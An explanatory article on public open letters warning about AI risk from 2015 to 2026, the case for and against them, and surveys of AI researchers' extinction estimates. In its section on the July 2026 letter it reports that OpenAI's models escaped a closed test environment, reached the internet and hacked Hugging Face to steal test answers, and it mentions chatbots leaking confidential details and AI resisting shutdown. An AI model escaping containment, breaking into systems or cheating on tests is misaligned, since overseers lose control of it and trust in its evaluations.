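# Open letters and science-fiction framings in public debate about AI risk

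## The main open letters on AI risk, 2015 to 2026

Open letters on AI risk are public statements in which researchers, executives and other public figures warn that artificial intelligence could do great harm, in some versions even cause human extinction, and usually ask someone to act. Their drafters address them to governments, companies or everyone, and their influence comes from who signs them. Eight such letters, published between January 2015 and July 2026, are central to the public debate about these warnings. Their claims and requests differ considerably, and several later disputes depend on their exact wording.

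*Existential risk* is the possibility that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. *Superintelligence* is an AI that outperforms people at nearly all intellectual tasks. *Present harms* are the damage AI already causes or contributes to, such as discrimination, fraud, lost jobs and deepfakes (fabricated images or recordings of real people). *Framing* means presenting an issue in a way that emphasizes some aspects over others. For example, an editor can frame AI research as science fiction without changing the text of a news story by putting a picture of a killer robot from a film above it.

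### 2015: a research agenda and a weapons ban

The first letter came out of a private conference convened by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit founded in 2014 to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale risks, and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and of both organisations, paid for the conference, according to CRASSH, a humanities research centre at Cambridge. The Institute released the letter on 11 January 2015, the date of Galef's announcement, *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (2015).

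The Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) is mild. The signatories described steady progress in speech recognition, image classification, translation and self-driving vehicles, and a cycle in which small improvements had become worth large sums and so attracted more investment. They thought the possible benefits were huge and called the eradication of disease and poverty "not unfathomable". They described the risks only as "potential pitfalls", and the letter mentions neither extinction nor superintelligence. They asked only for more research on making AI robust and beneficial, explaining that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do."

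A 12-page document attached to the letter gave examples of such research, covering liability law for autonomous vehicles and weapons, machine ethics, privacy, and the technical problem of getting systems to behave as intended. According to Stop Killer Robots, a campaign against autonomous weapons, the document's drafters included Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the standard AI textbook, and Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and co-founder of the Institute.

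According to its web page, the letter has 11,251 signatures. Many of the prominent signatories were academics, but some worked in industry. All three co-founders of DeepMind signed, as did Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI laboratory, and Geoffrey Hinton, who worked at both the University of Toronto and Google. Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and Jen-Hsun Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, also signed.

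A letter on AI weapons followed six months later, with a much more specific request. It was Russell's idea, according to GBH (2015), and the Future of Life Institute organised it. Russell and Toby Walsh, an AI professor in Sydney, announced it on 28 July 2015 at an AI conference in Buenos Aires. By then, more than 1,700 AI and robotics researchers and over 11,000 other people had signed it, according to Tegmark's *Open letter on AI weapons* (2015). The letter now has 34,378 signatures.

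The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) defines autonomous weapons as those that select and engage targets without human intervention. The definition includes armed quadcopters that hunt for people who meet set criteria, but excludes cruise missiles and drones whose human pilots make the targeting decisions. The letter claims that such weapons are feasible "within years, not decades", and that a global arms race is "virtually inevitable" if any major military power pushes ahead. It argues that because the weapons need no rare materials, they would become cheap and reach the black market, where terrorists, dictators and warlords could buy them. It calls for "a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control." Of the eight letters, this one is closest to the killer robots of film, although the danger it describes comes from people using machines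 to kill rather than from AI escaping human control.

### 2023: a pause and a single sentence

The next letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, is dated 22 March 2023. OpenAI had launched its chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022 and released GPT-4, the more capable model behind it, in March 2023. Struckman and Kupiec (2023), who interviewed early signatories at MIT for *Why They're Worried*, report that institute staff drafted the letter and collected signatures from hundreds of researchers and industry figures weeks before publication. Not all of those early signatories agreed with every line.

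The letter opens by claiming that AI with "human-competitive intelligence" can pose profound risks to society and humanity. It describes laboratories in an "out-of-control race" to build ever stronger "digital minds" that nobody, including their makers, can understand or reliably control. Four questions follow. Should we let machines flood our information channels with propaganda? Should we automate away all jobs, including the fulfilling ones? Should we develop nonhuman minds that might come to outnumber and replace us? Should we risk losing control of our civilisation? The first two concern harms that had begun or seemed close, and the last two concern existential risk. One footnote covers both kinds of concern, citing Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues on the harms of language models.

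What the signatories asked for was specific:

- All AI laboratories should "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4.
- The pause should be public and verifiable and include all key actors. If the laboratories could not arrange it quickly, governments should impose a moratorium.
- During the pause, laboratories and independent experts should write shared safety protocols, audited from outside, that would make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".
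- Developers should work with policymakers on new regulators, tracking of large computing clusters, watermarks for synthetic content, liability for harm and public money for safety research.

The pause did not cover AI in general. The Institute repeated this nine days later in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), which exempted other AI research and systems already on the market.

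Published signature counts for this letter conflict. The safer figure is the lower one, 31,810, from the letter's own page. Aguirre (2024), a co-founder of the Institute, similarly wrote in *The Pause Letter* that it had more than 30,000 signatures a year after publication. Struckman and Kupiec reported over 50,000 in less than two months.

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published the 22-word *Statement on AI Risk*. It begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and ranks that risk with pandemics and nuclear war. It contains no argument, timetable or policy. According to its preamble, the statement is short because people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and because it was meant to create "common knowledge" of how many experts took those risks seriously. In the technical sense, something is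 common knowledge when everybody knows it and knows that everybody else knows it.

Fortune (2023) reported over 300 signatories at release. The Center for AI Safety's page lists names without a total. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists, head the list. The chief executives of three of the leading frontier AI companies (those building the most capable models) also signed: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. So did Bill Gates, a member of the US Congress and several professors at Chinese universities. No leader of Meta signed, as the Center noted in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). In the same release, Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, named malicious use, misinformation and disempowerment as immediate risks that the world was already grappling with, and said that companies and governments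 "need to also seriously confront" the threat to human existence. The signed statement, a single sentence, includes none of these remarks. The Center has since retitled the page *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*.

### 2024: employees ask for the right to speak

Thirteen people signed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, dated 4 June 2024. Eleven were current or former employees of OpenAI, and two came from Google DeepMind. Six of the OpenAI signatories stayed anonymous, including four who still worked there. Bengio, Hinton and Russell endorsed the letter but did not sign it.

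They listed risks that included worsening inequality, manipulation, misinformation, and a loss of control that could end in human extinction. Their main claim was that AI companies know a great deal about what their systems can do and how weak their safeguards are, but have little obligation to tell governments and none to tell the public. In their view, this made employees some of the few people who could hold the companies to account, but confidentiality agreements kept them quiet. They argued that ordinary whistleblower law did little to help because it protects people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks that concerned them were not yet illegal.

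The signatories asked the companies for four commitments. A company should not enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risk, or punish such criticism by taking away money an employee has earned. It should set up an anonymous channel for raising concerns about risk with its board, regulators and a qualified independent body. It should support open criticism as long as trade secrets are protected. It should not retaliate against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed. The signatories accepted that once a proper anonymous channel existed, employees should try it before publishing. The letter contains no request about the pace or direction of AI development.

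### October 2025 and March 2026: prohibition and a wider coalition

The Future of Life Institute returned to the issue of AI development itself on 22 October 2025 with its *Statement on Superintelligence*, whose launch Nolan (2025) reported that day in *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and 'AI godfathers' call on AI*. Signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that the work will be safe and controllable and there is "strong public buy-in". According to a short paragraph of context, many leading companies aim to build, within the coming decade, systems that significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, which raises concerns ranging from economic obsolescence and lost liberties to national security and possible extinction.

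Readers can interpret this demand more or less strictly. Russell, who signed, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a proposal to require adequate safety measures. Hardin (2026) included his comment in the Institute's release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*. However, the text uses the word "prohibition", has no end date, and does not name a body to decide when scientists agree or when the public has consented.

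The Center for AI Safety's newsletter described the signatories as the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. Bengio, Hinton and Russell signed, along with Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck from the American right, Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser, and a retired chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff. Evangelical leaders signed, as did a papal adviser on AI, five Nobel laureates, and the Duke and Duchess of Sussex. The statement's own page has shown 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from the same petition on the campaign site Ekō. The Institute's index of its letters lists 134,015.

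The following spring, much of this coalition backed a far longer text, the Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). It came out of several workshops and a meeting in New Orleans on 26–28 January, where the participants ratified it. They announced it on 4 March. Hardin (2026), in *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition*, counted 33 principles under five headings: human control, concentration of power, human experience, liberty, and corporate responsibility.

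The first heading repeats the superintelligence prohibition almost word for word and adds that powerful systems must have an off-switch and that nobody should design AI to copy itself, improve itself autonomously or resist shutdown. Most of the other principles have little to do with extinction. The signatories want companies to test chatbots before release for effects such as increased suicidal thinking, much as drug makers test medicines. They also want labels on AI-generated content that people could mistake for human work, no legal personhood for AI, and legal liability for developers. They call for criminal penalties for executives responsible for prohibited systems aimed at children or for systems that cause catastrophic harm. They criticize a "race to replace" people in jobs, relationships and decisions.

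*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* has the support of 908 people and 313 organisations, according to its website. The organisations include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Congress of Christian Leaders. The individuals include Mustafa Suleyman, one of the DeepMind co-founders who signed the first letter in 2015. Signatories commit only to the "spirit" of the principles. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute, an arm of the largest American union federation, used that latitude to publish a supplementary statement, in which it puts work at the centre of AI policy and refuses to accept that AI adoption is inevitable.

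### July 2026: a request from inside the companies

In February 2026, hundreds of Google and OpenAI staff signed an open letter titled "We Will Not Be Divided". It urged their employers to refuse Pentagon demands to use AI models for domestic mass surveillance and for killing without human oversight, as Engadget reported in *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic*. Another letter that summer was about the technology itself.

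*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) came out on 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken out of a closed test environment, reached the open internet and hacked into the AI company Hugging Face to steal the answers to a test. The statement's central claim is that the leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research", and that there is a real risk that AI's abilities then grow faster than anyone's capacity to understand or control the resulting systems. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, explains that in this process, which researchers call recursive self-improvement, AI systems take over the work of designing their successors, and each generation may build the next one faster than people could. Society might therefore need "the option to buy time". But competition discourages every company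 and country from slowing down alone, and the tools for a coordinated slowdown do not exist.

The signatories therefore make one request, that the US government back international work on the technical means and the rules with which the world could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development." They do not ask anyone to slow down now. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, stressed that the letter was "not a call to stop". CNN reported, in a story that ABC7 carried under the headline *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), that staff had urged the government to slow AI down. Both accounts describe the same sentence, but CNN's presents a request for the means to slow AI development as a request to slow it.

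The statement's own page gives 1,171 signatories, though the count was 1,134 on the first day and the programmer Simon Willison recorded 1,324 within a week. A launch-day copy of the list by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), *Pacing the Frontier*, has 867 named and 267 anonymous signatories. The named signatories include Amodei and several other Anthropic co-founders, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google's vice president for AI safety and alignment.

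Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, supported the initiative, according to The Standard's *Tech employees call for US backed global effort to manage risks*. Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) that Altman told reporters OpenAI had helped shape the wording. Both OpenAI and Anthropic publicly endorsed the result.

### How the requests and the signatories changed

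| Date | Letter | Organiser | Signatures on its own page | Request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan 2015 | Research priorities | Future of Life Institute | 11,251 | More research on robust and beneficial AI |
| July 2015 | Autonomous weapons | Future of Life Institute | 34,378 | Ban on offensive weapons beyond meaningful human control |
| March 2023 | Pause | Future of Life Institute | 31,810 | Six-month halt to training above GPT-4 |
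| May 2023 | Extinction risk | Center for AI Safety | No total (over 300 at release) | "Global priority"; no policy |
| June 2024 | *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* | Company staff | 13 | Four protections for employees who speak out |
| Oct 2025 | Superintelligence | Future of Life Institute | 71,390 | Prohibition until scientists and the public agree |
| March 2026 | *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* | Future of Life Institute and coalition | 908 people, 313 organisations | 33 principles |
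| July 2026 | *Pacing the Frontier* | Company staff, two nonprofits | 1,171 | US support for tools to pace AI development |

The 2023 pause letter and the 2025 call for prohibition would have required companies to stop the most work immediately, while the 2026 employee statement would not have required them to stop anything, so the requests did not get steadily stricter. The senders and recipients did change. In 2023 a nonprofit asked the laboratories to stop, and wanted governments to step in if they did not. In 2026 laboratory employees asked a government to make stopping possible, because they said none of their employers could do it alone.

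Axios described this as a cause passing from sceptics and academics to the companies' co-founders and chief scientists. That is right about who now leads, but it understates the industry's part in the early letters, since people from DeepMind, Google and Facebook signed in January 2015. Some of the change also reflects signatories' career moves. Anca Dragan and Dawn Song signed the extinction statement as Berkeley professors and *Pacing the Frontier* as vice presidents at Google and Meta. Ilya Sutskever was a Google researcher when he signed in 2015, chief scientist of OpenAI in 2023 and, by 2026, at his own company, Safe Superintelligence.

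Amodei had signed both the extinction statement and *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked for an option to slow down. He soon went further in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), where he argued that companies, including his own, must now improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing the risks has time to keep up.

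## The case that public warnings inform

Supporters of the letters argue that people who build AI have a duty to tell the public what they know, that a joint statement lets worried people find each other and helps companies to be cautious, and that even a small chance of an enormous loss deserves attention. A reader can accept any one of these arguments without the others, but most of them assume that a signature is good evidence of what the signatory believes. Interviews with signatories and surveys of AI researchers help test that assumption.

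### What insiders owe the public

In 2024, OpenAI and Google DeepMind staff asked for a right to warn, arguing that employees know much that outsiders do not. Supporters argue that if those employees come to think something dangerous is coming, they should tell the people it would affect.

Some signatories of *Pacing the Frontier*, the July 2026 statement by employees of AI companies, did the same in personal comments on its website. Matthew Rahtz, a Google engineer who had spent three years evaluating what AI models can do, wrote that "the recent pace of progress has been a shock." Stephanie Chan, a research scientist at Google with a decade in the field, reported being surprised every few months despite repeatedly updating predictions. Dawn Song of Meta pointed to two sets of tests, CyberGym and ExploitGym, in which AI agents found and exploited real software vulnerabilities.

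These comments differ in their value as evidence. Outsiders can examine the tests that Song mentions. Rahtz and Chan report only their own surprise at AI's progress, but this is still informative because they measure AI for a living. There is also a sociological reason to value such admissions. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research suggesting that the people closest to a technology tend to be less certain about it than people one step removed. It also recommends scepticism towards anyone with a financial or political stake in the assessment, and employees of AI companies have such a stake.

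### Common knowledge and cover

John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, gave a different reason for signing *Pacing the Frontier*. He wrote that it "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". The Center for AI Safety had also used the term "common knowledge" in 2023 to explain its one-sentence statement on extinction.

A public list of signatories can show researchers what their colleagues think, even if they learn nothing new about AI from it. Suppose most researchers at a company privately think the work is moving too fast, but each believes that the others disagree. Speaking up looks risky and pointless, so nobody does, and everyone takes the silence as confirmation. A confidential poll would inform whoever read the results, but the researchers would still not know about each other. A public list solves this problem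 because each signatory can see the others' names and knows that the others can see theirs.

This means a letter with no evidence in it can still be informative, which is a good answer to the complaint that the extinction statement contains no argument. But the signatories need to agree on what they are signing, or they will come away with a false belief about what their colleagues think. Anonymous signatures, which made up almost a quarter of the launch-day list in 2026, are less useful here because they add to the total without showing which colleagues are worried.

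One argument for public warnings is that they make it easier for competing AI companies to be cautious. Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan who signed the 2023 pause letter, told Struckman and Kupiec that AI companies "are not actively interested in destroying the world". He thought a pause was unlikely, partly because no company trusted the others to stop too. Peter Reiner, a professor at the University of British Columbia who works on the ethics of neuroscience, thought the letter "gives some cover to companies for being cautious." An executive who delays a product can point to the hundreds of respected researchers who asked for delay, and so look responsible instead of slow.

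Reiner believed that companies had slowed down as a result, but admitted it was impossible to know. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive who also signed, was doubtful. He did not think people with a once-in-a-lifetime chance to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks) would let a group of researchers get in their way.

By 2026 some people inside the companies were making Kuipers's point themselves. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote in his comment on *Pacing the Frontier* that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally." If he is right, giving companies cover to be cautious helps only a little. It makes caution less embarrassing, but a company that waits still loses ground to its rivals. That is a reason to ask a government for coordination, as the 2026 signatories did. Schulman wanted the laboratories to start designing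 coordination mechanisms before the government got involved.

### A low bar for very large losses

The philosopher Huw Price (2024) argues in *Big bang, low bar* that the worse a possible failure would be, the less probable it must be before we can safely ignore it. This argument does not require anyone to think disaster likely. Price thinks that engineers and doctors routinely follow this rule and that commentators on AI often forget it.

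His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Cold weather had stiffened the rubber seals in its booster rockets. Roger Boisjoly and other engineers at Thiokol, the company that supplied the seals, had warned of a catastrophe six months earlier, and the day before the launch they argued for hours against it. Thiokol's managers agreed at first, but NASA officials objected, one saying he was "appalled", and the managers overruled their engineers. NASA's management said it aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure. When Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the accident, asked NASA's engineers, they estimated the risk at about 1 in 100.

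Price concludes from this that we should listen to experts, expect them to bring unwelcome news, and be careful when people whose plans they threaten attack their motives. He then asks how safe AI would need to be. Commercial aviation has roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights, and he suggests that figure as a "very crude upper bound" on an acceptable risk to the species. It can only be an upper bound because a 1-in-10-million chance of losing all eight billion people still amounts to 800 expected deaths. The equivalent figure for *Challenger* is 0.07, based on a crew of seven and the engineers' odds of 1 in 100.

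Price, following the philosopher Heather Douglas, notes that we already set standards of proof according to which mistake would be worse. Emergency rooms treat many people for heart attacks they are not having, because missing a real one is so much worse. Criminal courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. Wrongly dismissing an extinction risk would be the worst mistake, so he concludes that those who want to set the concern aside must prove much more than those who raise it. He directed this argument at the journal *Nature*, whose editors had urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday.

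Price considers two objections. The first is that nobody has objective probabilities for AI disaster. He replies that the *Challenger* engineers had no large statistical trials either, and that risk managers routinely work with contested expert judgments because refusing to decide is also a decision. The second, known as Pascal's mugging, is that if tiny probabilities count whenever the stakes are high enough, anyone can win an argument by inventing a large enough catastrophe, and we would never launch anything. Price accepts that this is a reasonable worry in general, but he replies that we have to consider who is raising the alarm, and that the probabilities people put forward for AI are "very far from tiny".

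That second answer makes a philosophical argument depend on what experts believe. The argument works if many competent people assign a substantial probability to disaster, but it is much weaker if only a few famous ones do. It supports paying attention to the risk, but not any particular response. Slowing AI down has drawbacks too, such as delaying medical treatments, and Price does not weigh these against the harm of a missed warning. He wants the same community to work on both extinction risk and present harms, and does not think the first should take attention away from the second.

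### What signatories of the pause letter believed

Struckman and Kupiec tried to find out what people had meant by signing the 2023 pause letter. They emailed the first hundred signatories whose addresses were public and nearly every early signatory connected with MIT. They sent 143 emails and received 37 contributions, 21 through personal interviews and the rest through written forms. The respondents came from five continents and included retired academics, active researchers, law professors and chief executives. The study was coursework and was not peer reviewed, though the interviewees read and approved how it represented them.

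Almost none of the respondents had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. Perilli doubted that any signatory expected one. A large majority did not "envision the apocalyptic scenario that some parts of the document warn about", as one anonymous respondent put it. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought the request and the reasons for it were both wrong. Another respondent had not read the whole letter.

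They signed mostly to get attention from developers, regulators or the public. Vardi valued the letter as the first public statement in which many technology leaders said that AI was too important to leave to the free market. Baeza-Yates expected the famous names to give it impact. Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist in Johannesburg, said that nobody agrees with everything in such a document, but that "on average the sentiment is aligned with what I believe".

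Their own worries were mostly about present or near-future problems, such as misinformation, scams, people growing attached to chatbots, the power of a few companies and the treatment of low-paid workers who label data. Most mentioned lost jobs. Some feared extinction. James Koppel, a software researcher, argued that we should not build powerful AI if there is even a 1% chance that it would wipe out humanity, which is close to Price's reasoning. They all agreed that the unrestrained speed of AI development was wrong for the time.

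Struckman and Kupiec state plainly that their sample is biased. They approached people who had signed the letter, so they did not hear from researchers who rejected its caution or who shared it but disliked the proposal. Only about a quarter of those they contacted contributed, and MIT is overrepresented.

This bias weakens the finding about speed more than the finding about disagreement with the letter. People who signed a letter about slowing down will naturally say that AI is moving too fast, so their agreement on speed tells us little about AI researchers in general. But the bias cannot easily explain why the letter's supporters would reject much of its text.

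The interviews show that anyone who read the list of names as hundreds of experts predicting catastrophe, or expecting a pause, got the wrong impression. But people with very different ideas about what was going wrong shared a real unease about speed. In Schulman's terms, the letter created accurate common knowledge that many colleagues wanted more caution, and probably some false common knowledge about their reasons.

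Later drafters avoided part of this problem. The extinction statement has only one sentence, so its signatories could hardly disagree with most of it. The organisers of *Pacing the Frontier* published signatories' comments next to the text, and the comments show a similar range of motives. Gao wrote about surviving an "intelligence explosion", in which AI builds ever better AI. Edward Hughes, chief scientist at the company Inherent, wanted time to understand how people use advanced AI together. Christian Ryan of Anthropic was concerned about "the liberties of the free world". But only 76 of the 1,171 signatories have comments on the page, and the others' reasons are unknown.

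### What surveys of AI researchers show

A letter attracts people who are already worried, while a survey goes to a whole field and ideally gets answers from the unworried too. The two groups' views can differ greatly. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), people attending an event on the subject at Harvard were asked beforehand how likely AI was to cause human extinction or severe disempowerment, and their median answer was in the range of 40–60%. AI researchers who answered a very similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5%. Slightly different wording and two more years of AI progress may explain some of the gap, but much of it probably comes from who chose to attend.

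The most quoted number in this debate, 5%, comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, an October 2023 survey by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues that a peer-reviewed journal published two years later. They wrote to about 20,000 people who had recently published in six leading AI venues, and 2,778 took part. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the headlines were all variations on the claim that researchers see a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity.

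The researchers divided the survey's respondents at random among three versions of a question. The 1,321 people who answered the general version estimated how likely it was that progress in AI would wipe out humanity or leave it disempowered in a "similarly permanent and severe" way. This version had no deadline and covered futures in which people survive but permanently lose control. The second version limited the outcome to the next hundred years, and the third limited it to cases caused by human inability to control advanced AI. Almost everyone also answered a separate question about the long-run effects of machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, with "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" as one of five possible outcomes.

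The median was 5% on every question except the one about loss of control, where it was 10%. But extinction caused by losing control of AI cannot be more likely than extinction caused by AI in general, because the first is one case of the second. Most plausibly, naming a cause makes the outcome easier to imagine, or people's estimates are rough. Either way, the difference between 5% and 10% does not mean much.

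The 5% median also doesn't show how much researchers disagree. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, examined the 1,321 individual answers to the general question. Even without the highest and lowest twentieth, the answers ranged from 0% to 70%, and the mean was 16.2%, about three times the median.

#### Was the survey biased?

Scientific American suggested that the survey leaned towards alarm. O'Donovan and colleagues object that an organisation focused on existential risk ran it. They also say that asking researchers for probabilities treats them as if they could see the future and leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk.

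Katja Grace, who led the survey, answers many such criticisms in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so most people could not have known that extinction would come up. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end. The strongest reply is that the median was also 5% among people who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. These people are unlikely to have joined to promote a cause.

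This makes it hard to believe that activists produced the result. But if people who have barely considered a question give the same number as everyone else, the number may mean little more than "unlikely, but I can't rule it out". Also, 85% of the people invited did not take part. Grace's team compared the demographics of respondents and nonrespondents, but that cannot show what the nonrespondents think about AI.

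Grace rightly claims only that the survey disproves a once-common assumption that nobody who worked in AI was worried about extinction. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. Even among those who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, almost half gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. Price's answer to Pascal's mugging depends on this fact.

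#### Where the field and the letters differ

The same survey provides less support for the letters' recommendations. Grace and colleagues asked which pace of AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose slower progress, 27% the current speed and 39% faster progress. The unease about speed shared by the pause letter's signatories was therefore a minority view in the field seven months later. More than half of respondents also thought that people's concerns about future AI risks were largely or almost entirely due to misunderstandings of AI research.

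On the other hand, 70% of respondents wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority than it had, up from 49% in 2016. That was roughly the request in the mild first letter of 2015. The respondents also took seriously the idea behind the 2026 employee statement. After reading an argument that AI which does nearly all research could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years, the median respondent gave it about an even chance of being broadly correct.

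In June and July 2024, O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London sent a survey to almost 100,000 researchers who had published AI papers, and analysed 4,260 responses. They asked an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and only about 3% of the answers named existential risk. Malicious use (11%), misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) and jobs (7%) were all more common. Most respondents (87%) thought the benefits of AI outweighed or balanced its risks.

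This is broadly compatible with the 2023 survey. Someone can believe there is a 10% chance of catastrophe this century and still name misinformation as the biggest worry because it is already happening. The 2023 respondents had similar priorities, with 86% saying that false information such as deepfakes deserved substantial or extreme concern, a larger share than for any other scenario on the list.

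The 3% figure also depends on how the team sorted the answers. Ananya Karanam, who did most of the sorting, points out in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that a larger group worried about the control or "alignment" of advanced AI, meaning whether it will do what people intend. That category had another 4% of answers. Adding the categories for advanced AI, general safety and disempowerment still gives a small minority, 12% at most, since one answer could count in several categories. The survey is also limited because it was only in English and the analysis covered about 4% of the people invited, compared with 15% for the 2023 survey.

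Together, the two surveys support a limited version of the extinction statement. Many researchers think the risk is large enough to matter, but few rank it as their top concern. Both findings are compatible with the statement, which called for making the reduction of extinction risk "a" global priority.

#### How old the evidence is

Both surveys are out of date in such a fast-moving field. Their respondents answered at least two years before OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and before employees of the leading companies warned that they might be close to automating AI research. AI Impacts ran its survey again in 2024, but according to its FAQ, the results are still to come. In November 2026, Kauk still used the 2023 survey as the human benchmark for the answers of 241 language models.

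The newest expert figures come from *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), which draws on a panel that the Forecasting Research Institute surveys repeatedly. In May and June 2026, AI experts on the panel estimated how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. In a scenario where AI can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical tasks by 2030, the median estimate was five times as high as in one where it remains a capable assistant. The institute chose the panel's members, so they do not represent the field in the way a mass survey tries to, and a catastrophe on this scale could fall far short of extinction.

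The table shows these estimates alongside those from a 2022 forecasting exercise by Karger and colleagues, which Grace and colleagues summarise. The participants in that exercise included superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting events.

| Who answered | When | Outcome caused by AI | Median probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (Karger and colleagues) | 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
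| AI experts (Karger and colleagues) | 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| AI researchers (Grace and colleagues) | 2023 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, no deadline | 5% |
| AI researchers (Grace and colleagues) | 2023 | The same, through loss of control | 10% |
| AI experts (Forecasting Research Institute) | 2026 | Death of over 10% of humanity by 2100, if progress is slow | 2% |
| AI experts (Forecasting Research Institute) | 2026 | The same, if progress is rapid | 10% |

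The table cannot show whether experts have become more worried since 2023, because the outcomes differ. But every group's median is far above the 1-in-10-million bar that Price borrowed from aviation, even the superforecasters', which is the lowest by a wide margin.

#### What a list of names leaves out

Informed people may disagree about AI risk partly because some have had less exposure to AI safety than others. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that the experts who know least about AI safety are also the least concerned. (P(doom) is slang for a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes extinction or a comparable disaster.) Supporters of the letters can take this as a sign that learning about the subject makes people worry, but it could equally be that worried people are more likely to learn about it.

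*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to break arguments about AI made by guests on the Lex Fridman podcast into individual premises, then compared optimists with pessimists. On existential risk, the two sides differed mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about cause and effect. Yann LeCun, who considers the danger overstated, and Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks nobody can control superintelligence permanently, both regard human extinction as unacceptable and agree about what AI can do now. They disagree about how fast it will improve and whether people could recover from a failure.

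Evidence could in principle settle questions like these, and readers would need to hear the reasons on both sides to judge them. A list of signatures can show the public that many knowledgeable people are worried, which is true and was once widely doubted, but it doesn't give those reasons, so it can't show whether the worry is justified.

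## The case that the warnings distract and advertise

Many critics of the letters accept that the signatories are sincerely worried, but object to the effects of saying so in public. They make two arguments, often together. The distraction hypothesis is that attention to existential risk reduces attention to present harms and to the people responsible for them. The advertisement argument is that anyone who warns that a product could end the world is also calling it immensely powerful, which is what an AI company would like investors and customers to believe.

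Either argument could be right without the other. A retired professor with no financial stake in AI could still draw a legislator's attention away from wrongful arrests by warning of extinction. A company could attract investors with a frightening warning without making anyone care less about deepfakes. The danger could be real even if both arguments are right.

### Harms already under way

In *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, published in AI Snake Oil, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied to the 2023 pause letter. They agreed with the letter's drafters that misinformation, safety and the effect on labour are three of the main risks of AI. But they objected that in each case the drafters had chosen a speculative version of the problem and ignored one that was already hurting people.

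| Issue | The letter's worry | The harm Narayanan and Kapoor saw already | Their examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | Machines flooding the world with propaganda | People relying on AI tools that get facts wrong | CNET found errors in 41 of 77 financial articles it had drafted with an automated tool |
| Labour | Machines taking all the jobs | AI tools shifting power from workers to a few companies | Image generators built on artists' work without pay or credit; people filtering toxic content for ChatGPT for under $2 an hour |
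| Safety | Nonhuman minds and loss of control | Security holes in products already in use | Users had extracted confidential details from almost every chatbot released |

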